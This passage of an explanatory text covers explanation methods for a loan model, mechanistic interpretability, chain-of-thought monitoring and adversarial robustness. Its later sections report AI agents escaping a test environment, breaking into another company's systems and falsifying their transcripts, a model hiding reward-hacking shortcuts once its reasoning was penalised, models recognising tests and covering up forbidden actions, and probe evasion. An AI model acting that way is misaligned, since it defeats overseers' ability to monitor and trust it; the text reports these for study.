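The units determine which of these changes is smallest. If money is measured in thousands, cutting the debt is a change of 10 and removing one missed payment is a change of 1, so the closest counterfactual is to have missed one fewer payment. That doesn't help someone who has already missed it. If money is measured in tens of thousands, both are changes of 1. The bank could exclude changes that applicants can't make, but it would still have to decide how to weigh a change in debt against a change in income.

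For a network, software searches for a nearby application that succeeds, usually without a guarantee that it is the nearest. Günther and colleagues call a successful application a *strong* counterfactual if it is guaranteed to be the nearest, and a *weak* one otherwise. Both kinds show that one particular altered application would have succeeded, but only a strong counterfactual shows that every smaller change would still have led to a refusal.

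### Breaking the model to test the explanation

Nobody has a list of a network's true reasons for its decisions to compare explanations with. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested explanations without such a list by damaging the model and checking whether the explanation changed.

*Saliency maps* highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network's answer. The simplest kind uses the *gradient*, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. In one test of these maps, researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back until all the weights were random. In another, they shuffled the labels on the training pictures and trained a network to memorise them with more than 95% accuracy. On new pictures, this network did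 no better than guessing. If a method explains what a network has learned, its maps in both tests should look very different from those for the normally trained network.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the network's weights. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any training. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients between a blank input and the real one, had a mixed result. After the researchers had randomised several parts of the network, the pattern of evidence for and against the label no longer matched the original, but a bird's outline was still visible, so someone judging by eye could have accepted the map as genuine.

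Failing a sanity check is a serious problem for a method, but these tests can mislead too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the pictures used. Plain gradients and Guided BackProp both passed when each picture was built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label.

Passing the weight test shows only that a model's maps depend on its weights. The maps could still highlight the wrong regions. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new image classifier and found that its maps changed a great deal. It concluded that the highlighted regions were "indeed what the model sees", which the test cannot establish.

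### When explanations disagree

Methods can disagree even when each works as intended. The table shows four explanations of the applicant's 40% risk, including one from occlusion, a simple method that withholds one feature at a time and records how far the estimate falls.

| Method | Debt | Missed payments | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, compared with applicants in general | 12.5 | 17.5 | Why is the risk 40% and not 10%? |
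| SHAP, compared with people who have missed payments | 15 | 0 | Why is the risk 40% and not 25%? |
| LIME, with the weights used above | 14 | 19 | Which weighted sum best imitates the network near this application? |
| Occlusion | 15 | 20 | How far does the estimate fall without this one feature? |

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features came out on top, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. They rarely worried about differences in the raw scores, since the methods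 use different scales.

The team then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. Their simplest measure was the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

If two explanations each list five features and share three, their agreement is 0.6. Stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same rank or direction. The methods disagreed more on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 features each, than on data about 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven each. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave fewer than 10% of the top words the same rank. The amount of disagreement also depends partly on what counts as a feature. On photographs, LIME and SHAP scored patches of the picture, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. When two gradient methods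 scored single pixels, the correlation was 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations to learn how people choose between conflicting ones. When participants saw a conflict involving SHAP, they chose SHAP 67% of the time. They chose Gradient × Input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, only 7% of the time. The most common reasons were that a method had better theory or was more recent (33%), that an explanation matched intuition (32%) and that LIME or SHAP suited data in tables (23%). Relying on intuition is risky. Someone who rejected LIME's result because "Posting" seemed an absurd reason to call a post atheist would have missed a real fault in the model.

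Fourteen of the participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested using a measure such as faithfulness. The often-quoted finding that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people. It shows that practitioners lacked a settled procedure, but the sample is too small to establish how common each habit is. The freedom to choose an explanation also allows abuse, because people can produce explanations that conceal what drives a model.

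*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that explanation methods agree about it, and lets developers control how much they agree. This could spare a loan officer from contradictory explanations. But the training changes the model as well as the explanations, and two methods that agree may both be wrong.

### No free lunch

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed why so many methods disagree. They proved that eight of them, including LIME, SHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients, can all be described as fitting a simple function to a complicated one in some neighbourhood:

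g* = the g that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x, ξ), for ξ drawn from Z

Here ξ is a random change to the application x, Z is the neighbourhood the changes come from, and ℓ is the mismatch between the network f and the simple function g. LIME and SHAP switch features off and match the network's outputs, though they weight the results differently. SmoothGrad, another of the eight, adds random noise to every feature and matches the network's gradients.

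Such methods can disagree even about the bank's readable formula. Before the formula converts its sum into a probability, the gradient is 0.05 for debt and −0.03 for income, so debt ranks higher. Gradient × Input multiplies these by the applicant's debt of 20 and income of 40, which gives 1.0 and −1.2, so income ranks higher. Both results are exact, but the gradient measures the effect of adding another thousand to debt or income, while Gradient × Input measures the contribution of the whole amount compared with zero. In Brooks's terms, this disagreement is essential, so better software will not remove it.

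The no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues turns this into a general limit. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any simple function of the chosen kind could have over all possible inputs. An explanation that is accurate in its own neighbourhood is still one of these functions, so its error must be at least d at some input. The explanation will perform poorly on a second neighbourhood that includes this input. The proof assumes very little about the model, but the limit does not apply when the model is as simple as the explanation, since d is then zero.

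This limit is modest, because the second neighbourhood might contain only applications that the bank will never receive. The theorem also allows for a best explanation, defined by the formula above, once someone has chosen a neighbourhood and a measure of mismatch.

The choice of neighbourhood matters for testing explanations as well as for making them. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions at a time from models trained on national life-expectancy data and on 9,871 applications for home-equity credit. They altered the features that each explanation ranked as least important, which should barely affect the output if the ranking is right. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did best when those features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when random noise was added to them. A company could therefore make its preferred method come out ahead by choosing a test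 that favours that method.

### What attribution scores cannot reveal

A refused applicant may want to know whether paying off debt would lower the estimated risk, and an engineer whether the network uses postcodes at all. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients may be no better than guessing at questions like these, even when the software calculates the scores perfectly.

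Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. *Completeness* means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the reference group. *Linearity* means that if a model adds together a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. These properties sound desirable, but the problem appears even in a network whose only feature is debt. Suppose the reference group's average risk is 20% and an applicant who owes 20,000 has a risk of 30%. Completeness requires debt's score to be 10 points. At 20,000, risk may still be rising with debt in one such network and falling after an earlier peak in another. The score is 10 in both, so the applicant can't tell from it whether owing a little less would lower the risk.

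The general proof makes two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around the applicant's value, with part of the reference group outside the range in question. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple bent lines outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size can. A model can then behave in any chosen way near the applicant and still produce any chosen score, because what it does far away can make up the difference. For any rule that reads the model's behaviour from the scores,

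sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when it is absent. Both are calculated for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which is as good as the best rule.

Attribution methods may work better on trained networks than on the least favourable model. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. For 20 cases at a time, they varied features by up to 10% of their range in each direction, recorded the network's response, and tried to predict it from the attribution scores. Despite SHAP's elegant properties, both it and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on data in tables, though not on images.

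The Shapley calculation still divides the 30 points correctly. The theorem applies only when someone uses the result to predict what would happen if a feature changed. It also doesn't cover every method; gradients, for example, are reliable for small enough changes.

The surest approach is to put the question to the network directly. To find out whether a debt of 10,000 would get the applicant accepted, the bank can enter 10,000 and look at the result. A question about a whole range takes more work, but it can come with a guarantee. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether any value of a feature within a distance δ would change the output by more than ε. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate L, testing n random values will detect such a change with a probability of at least

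1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and will never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 5% and ε = 1%, five tests give a 92% chance of detection. The cost rises steeply when several features vary together, and for ten features Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 tests. That is still practical for a loan model, provided that the engineer knows L and has asked a precise question.

### What else the recipient needs to know

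Günther and colleagues extended these negative results to counterfactuals and to other kinds of model in a version of their paper dated November 2026. They consider someone who knows the network's output for one application and then receives an explanation. The explanation is *informative* if it narrows down what the network might predict for other applications.

If the model could be arbitrarily complex, gradients, SHAP and weak counterfactuals are not informative. An applicant who learns that a debt of 10,000 would have led to acceptance cannot be sure that a debt of 9,900 would have too. Collecting any finite number of these explanations does not help. Strong counterfactuals are informative because they establish the outcome for every smaller change, but ordinary software is not guaranteed to produce them.

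Explanations become informative when the recipient also knows that the model is simple or changes slowly. Suppose the bank states that the estimated risk would be 20% with a debt of 10,000, and that the risk never changes by more than one percentage point per thousand of debt. The applicant can then work out that any debt between 10,000 and 15,000 would keep the risk within the 25% limit. But banks do not automatically know this maximum rate of change for their networks. They would have to build a network that guarantees one, prove one for an existing network, or use a model simple enough to read directly. People turned to post hoc explanations because their models were complex, yet these results support Günther and colleagues' view that such explanations are dependable for every case only when the model is already simple.

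Their standard is strict because it counts only what a recipient can rule out with certainty, even though a hundred consistent explanations might make some possibilities very unlikely. The results also cover only data in tables. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still give useful hints to an engineer looking for bugs, who can test each one. An applicant deciding whether to sell a car to pay off a debt needs more reliable information.

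Other researchers have changed the form of the explanation. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions, while scores for *groups* of features can succeed. In the loan example, adding 10 points for debt, 15 for missed payments and 5 for the combination to the 10% starting point reproduces all four of the network's estimates, which scores for debt and missed payments alone cannot do. But the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of features, so a full account of a 20-feature model would be unreadable.

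These methods raise the same issues in generative AI. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) adapts LIME's approach to language models and image editors. The method alters the words in a prompt, measures how much the output changes, and fits a weighted sum that scores each word. As with loans, someone has to decide which altered prompts count as close to the original. Someone also has to choose how to measure the difference between two texts.

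In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) proposed a framework that covers attribution, counterfactuals, readable rules and the explanations that language models write. Han and colleagues had unified eight methods by showing that they perform the same kind of calculation. Zhong's framework instead records how each explanation was produced, including the question, audience, evidence, assumptions and the steps between them. It does not test whether an explanation is faithful or understood. For the bank, such a record would at least show that missed payments scored 0 because the comparison was with other people who had missed payments.

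## Can reading a large model's internals show that it is safe?

The bank could get a dependable answer about its network by asking a precise question, such as whether a debt of 10,000 would lead to acceptance. Some worries are harder to state so precisely. Suppose the bank also uses a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, to read applicants' letters and payslips and recommend a decision. The managers want to know whether the model would behave worse when nobody was checking. Trial applications can't settle this if the model can distinguish them from real ones, so the managers might want to look inside it.

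*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of a neural network's internal parts and what they compute. Its tools have uncovered specific problems in large models, including a model that its developer was about to release. These tools have not shown that any large model is free of problems, and one of the field's founders doubts that they will.

### From single decisions to mechanisms

LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals explain a single output in terms of its inputs, usually for someone with a stake in that decision. Mechanistic interpretability aims to reverse-engineer the model itself, so that a researcher could anticipate its behaviour in untested cases. Its users mostly build or audit models, and a diagram of a network's parts would be little help to an applicant who has been refused.

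Mechanistic interpretability also has a different community. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, traces the field to Chris Olah, who pursued it at Google, OpenAI and then Anthropic. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the safety organisation Apollo Research and universities. The podcaster Robert Wiblin says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

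In early work on image networks, researchers found single units, or *neurons*, that seemed to detect cars and that responded when wheel detectors were active in the lower part of the picture. But Amodei recalls that most neurons in language models responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. Anthropic's researchers called this *superposition*, meaning that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and letting the concepts overlap. Szegedy and colleagues had seen a hint of the problem in 2013, when random mixtures of units looked as meaningful as single ones.

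### Probes: finding a known concept

When a network processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations* and passes it on. A *linear probe* is a small model that predicts something from this list. It usually has the same form as the bank's original loan formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. To build a probe for forged payslips, the bank's engineers would run the language model on payslips they knew to be forged or genuine, record the activations and fit w and b by logistic regression.

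Probes take little compute and can run while the model is working, but someone has to know what to look for and collect labelled examples of it. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A model's activations might indicate that a payslip looks forged, for example, and the model might still recommend the loan.

### Sparse autoencoders: finding unknown concepts

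A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is designed to undo superposition by rewriting each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns at the same time. Ideally, each direction stands for one concept. Researchers call these directions "features", a word also used for inputs that people choose, such as income or debt. An SAE feature is instead a pattern across many neurons that training has produced, and somebody has to work out afterwards what it means.

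For directions d₁, d₂, … and strengths a₁, a₂, …, none of them negative, the SAE's reconstruction of h is

ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

and training minimises, on average over many activations,

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, an *L1 penalty*, adds to the loss for every active feature, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three concepts, using the directions (1, 0) for missed payments, (−0.5, 0.87) for job loss and (−0.5, −0.87) for forgery. The first neuron responds to all three, so its value alone is hard to interpret. A letter about losing a job might produce the activations (−1, 1.74), which is the job-loss direction at strength 2. Strengths of 0, 2 and 0 for the three concepts reproduce these activations exactly, but 1, 3 and 1 also work because equal amounts of the three directions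 cancel out. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first set and 0.5 for the second, so training leads to the first, which uses only one concept.

The penalty also makes the SAE understate concepts. If the accurate strength for job loss is 2, a strength of 1.95 scores slightly better in training, because it lowers the penalty by more than it adds in error. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, redesigned the SAE to reduce such biases.

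Anthropic used SAEs to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Features were often surprisingly specific, and one in Anthropic's research represented musical genres that express discontent. Since nobody can label millions of features by hand, the company used another AI system to describe them. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of the total.

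### Interventions: testing what causes a behaviour

A feature can accompany a behaviour without causing it. To find out, researchers change the feature and watch the output. The simplest way is to add some amount α of its direction to the activations:

h′ = h + αd

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

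Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied how a model withholds answers. They wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku got all of them right. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the computation and found that features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature and stopped the model from drawing on the correct answer. When they suppressed that one refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%.

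This is good evidence that the feature caused most of the effect. About nine questions remain unexplained, even though the team chose this behaviour because it was simple to trigger and measure. The team asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

Researchers can also trace a sequence of features, called a *circuit*. When a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. But by 2025, Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, largely by hand, and expected a model to contain millions.

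### How well do the tools work?

If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks such as spotting harmful requests. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by comparing SAEs with ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with *jailbreaks*, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. They tested the detectors on kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training data. The linear probes were nearly perfect and the SAEs did worse, although the team had hoped that a detector based on a few readable features would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. The team stopped prioritising basic research on SAEs.

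It was one task, though, and it favoured probes because the researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, said SAEs were "actually pretty great" at suggesting explanations that nobody had expected. He said they did worse than simpler tools when researchers wanted to detect or change a concept they could name.

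A more basic doubt is whether SAEs recover a model's real concepts at all. Nobody has a list of a language model's concepts to check against, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial data made from features they had chosen. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Artificial data may be harder or easier for an SAE than a real model's activations, but the result shows that a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

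The same doubt applies to a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences instead of the SAE's list of strengths. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a written description that auditors can read, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. It doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the team at Anthropic checked its main findings by other methods. The team also tested the tool on a benchmark in which AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately corrupted model. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without seeing the data used to corrupt the model.

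Other researchers have gone back to studying single neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that neurons in language models are easier to describe and predict than the field had assumed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, uses neurons to detect harmful text. The chosen neurons generally did this better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

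Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. These models score worse on tests of that knowledge, so they look safer, but most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An auditor who relied on the test scores would have missed this. This is a better reason to look inside a model than finding readable features there, however many there are.

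### Audits before release

Anthropic has used these tools on models it was preparing to sell. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the written descriptions produced by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that the model's activations sometimes represented the situation as a test when its text never mentioned one. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in normal use if the model recognises that it is being tested. This problem is similar to the bank managers' worry, and trial applications alone could not have exposed it.

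The finding gave the auditors reason to put less trust in some of their other evidence, but it was not a pass or a fail, and the team presents its discoveries as case studies. Google also combines several kinds of evidence. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) evaluates the risk of losing control of the model using descriptions of possible threats, an assessment of the model's alignment and a statement of key assumptions. The report also covers testing by outsiders.

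Internal evidence also helps after something has gone wrong. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes Anthropic's growing need to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Such investigations often depend on what a model represented internally when it acted.

### Amodei, Nanda and Hendrycks

Amodei made the best-known case for interpretability as an urgent safeguard. Developers set the conditions in which a model learns but do not design what it learns, so they can't rule out tendencies they never intended. Asking a model whether it is deceptive is unreliable because a deceptive model could lie. A scan of its internals, which Amodei compares to medical MRI, might reveal deception, a drive for power or weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. Amodei expected such scans to become reliable within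 five to ten years but feared that extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore set itself the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The essay also notes that an opaque model may be unusable for mortgage decisions where the law requires them to be explainable.

As evidence, Amodei cites an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams had to find it. Several teams found it, some of them helped by interpretability tools. The exercise is encouraging, but the teams knew there was a flaw to find. An auditor of a new model doesn't know whether there is one, and has to decide when a search that finds nothing has been thorough enough. If a scan covers 3% of a model's concepts and finds no problem, that is only weak evidence about the rest.

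Nanda (2025) accepts in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that a clever enough system could fake good behaviour, but argues that interpretability should be held to the same strict standard as tests of behaviour. Concepts overlap inside models, every current tool introduces errors, and high confidence about any complicated property of a complicated system is hard to justify. Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. The post originally attacked the claim that it was the only path, but Nanda revised this after rereading Amodei's essay, which does not explicitly make that claim.

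Nanda still wants interpretability as one safeguard among several, largely because it may fail in different cases from the others. Suppose a behavioural test and an internal probe each miss 20% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 4%. If they miss the same actions, together they still miss 20%. Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and even a 4% miss rate falls far short of that. The argument is about systems far more intelligent than people, and Nanda accepts that large numbers of AI researchers might find methods that humans have not.

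A harsher criticism comes from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott, writing in the online magazine AI Frontiers. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), they argue that researchers in the field misunderstand the kind of system they are studying. Nobody should expect to understand a large network neuron by neuron, they argue, just as meteorologists do not follow every molecule. A model may take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind may be a paragraph long. Reducing the model to such an explanation leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

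This is a strong objection to the hope of a complete explanation that a person could read, but a weaker one to answering narrow questions. An auditor who wants to know whether a model treats a situation as a test needs one fact about the model and can ignore most of the terabytes.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also say that a decade of work has produced almost nothing. Some of their examples are strong, such as DeepMind's study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Researchers spent months finding the parts of the model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The failure of saliency maps is a weaker example, because these maps explain single decisions and some kinds passed the randomisation tests. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer *representation engineering*, which Hendrycks helped to develop. It reads and alters patterns across many neurons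 without tracing the mechanism underneath. This method also works on a model's internals, so the disagreement is over how much detail is worth pursuing. The success of simple probes in DeepMind's comparison fits Hendrycks's side.

The two main company teams have since moved some way in this direction. In December 2025 Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring the results. According to Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks the field's grandest hope is "probably dead". On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic. His team had mainly worked towards a full understanding of neural networks, but now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 18 months.

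Neither team followed Hendrycks and Hiscott's advice to assume that the mechanistic approach will fail, and Anthropic justifies its change partly by saying that safety work needs interpretability more than before. The ambitious programme also still has supporters. OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote Goodfire's study of neurons.

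### Written reasoning

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. This *chain of thought* gives auditors more evidence, which they can read without special tools. Nanda thinks it is especially useful on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, where the model probably has to store intermediate results in the text. But like a post hoc explanation, the text may not match what the network computes.

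An incident in July 2026 showed both the value and the weakness of monitoring a model's written reasoning. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a blog post about the official reports, quotes OpenAI's statement that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The monitor was not running at the time. Investigators from two outside organisations later worked from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to falsify these records and had succeeded, on a small scale, in parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that one organisation evaluated. Henry found no mention of interpretability in either report. The investigators could not even query the main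 model, so they could not check the transcripts against its internals.

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of getting a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes its tests because it contains the expected answers. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

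Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's report. The 61% refers to how often the model used words associated with shortcuts. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving when its work was getting worse. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the model's reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less. This was a small run that did not feed into any released model, and Google analysed it after the fact. It shows that the effect can happen, but the percentages may not carry over to larger models.

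Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy removes one cause of models leaving things out of their written reasoning, but it does not help if they can solve problems while writing less. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that Astra would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets a model reason outside the usual written sequence.

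In response, Anthropic is working on monitors that inspect a model's activations while it runs. The bank could use one to flag applications where the language model's activations indicate a forged payslip but its output doesn't mention it. Google's accident suggests a need for caution here too, because if developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects something bad, the model might learn to avoid setting off the probe without otherwise changing its behaviour.

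## What does a robust model withstand?

The bank's managers may care more about whether a model keeps working when something changes than about what goes on inside it. A robust model keeps working only under the changes that someone has tested or proved it against, so a claim of robustness is incomplete unless it names those changes. The loan network, for example, might tolerate small errors in applicants' stated incomes and still fail in a recession.

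A model may face many kinds of change. Noise, blur and altered contrast can all make image models much less accurate, as Holzinger (2021) notes in *The Next Frontier*. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) describes a program that recognises people's activities from two wearable motion sensors and can become drastically less accurate if the device switches one off to save power. Much of the mathematical work on robustness, though, concerns small, deliberate changes to a single input.

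### Searching for the worst small change

An adversarial example is the result of a search. The searcher takes a real input x with the correct answer y, fixes a set Δ of permitted changes, and looks for the change δ that makes the model's error as large as possible:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ in Δ

Here L is the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is. The set usually contains every change below some size. One measure of size is the largest change to any single feature, which allows every pixel in a picture to change a little. Another is the straight-line distance between the old and new inputs, which limits the changes taken together.

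The bank's three-feature formula shows why such searches succeed. The applicant refused at 35% could get under the limit by understating the debt by 10,000 or overstating the income by 17,000. Misstating both by only 6,500 each would also work, bringing the estimate down to 24.6%. The worst change shifts every feature in the harmful direction at once, so in a model with thousands of features, thousands of small shifts can add up.

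A model's *standard accuracy* is the share of unaltered inputs it gets right. Its *robust accuracy* is the share it still gets right after the worst permitted change to each input.

Someone also has to decide which changes belong in the set, because no algorithm can. The estimated risk should fall if the applicant really earns 6,500 more and owes 6,500 less, but not if the applicant is lying. The formula receives the same numbers either way, so the bank has to check payslips. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues call choosing the right set a domain-specific question.

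### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights θ to minimise its average loss on the training data. *Adversarial training* minimises the average of the worst-case loss instead:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ in Δ ]

The computer searches for the most damaging change to each training example, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered examples, and then searches again, because the adjusted model has different weak points. These repeated searches slow training, which may also require more data.

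Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. Its search for adversarial inputs is approximate, so a model that withstands one search may fail against a better one. Tsipras and colleagues note that later attacks defeated many early defences. Researchers now usually test models with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attack methods, and publish the results on the RobustBench leaderboard.

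*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained models on that leaderboard with ordinary image classifiers. The table gives the results for the most robust model in each category. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger pictures in 1,000 classes.

| Pictures and permitted change | Robust model, unaltered pictures | Robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures |
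|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance of up to 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, each colour value by up to 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, each colour value by up to 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Getting 75% right under attack is an achievement, since attacks of this kind can reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to almost nothing. But the same model misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered pictures, while the best ordinary model misclassifies 0.5%. A buyer who saw only the 93.6% accuracy figure might not realise how much the protection had reduced it. *A.I. Robustness* (2022) reports that adversarial training can also widen gaps in accuracy between groups. The training has side effects on privacy and explanations too.

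Part of the accuracy gap between the robust models and the best ordinary ones comes from differences in design. Across the CIFAR-10 models in the first row's category, the gap averages 12.0 points against the best ordinary model but 7.6 against models of the same or a similar design. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist. The scores under attack are upper limits, since a stronger attack might find more errors.

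### A proof instead of a test

*Certified robustness* replaces the search with a proof that no permitted change can alter the model's answer. One method that works for large networks is *randomized smoothing*, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p₁ and every other answer has at most p₂, it stays the same for any change with a straight-line distance below

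R = (σ / 2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

Suppose the bank adds noise with a standard deviation of 2,000 to an applicant's income and debt, and the network accepts 90% of the noisy copies. Then R is about 2,560. An error of 1,500 in the income and 2,000 in the debt is a distance of 2,500, so the smoothed decision would still be to accept. If the network accepted 99% of the copies, R would be about 4,650.

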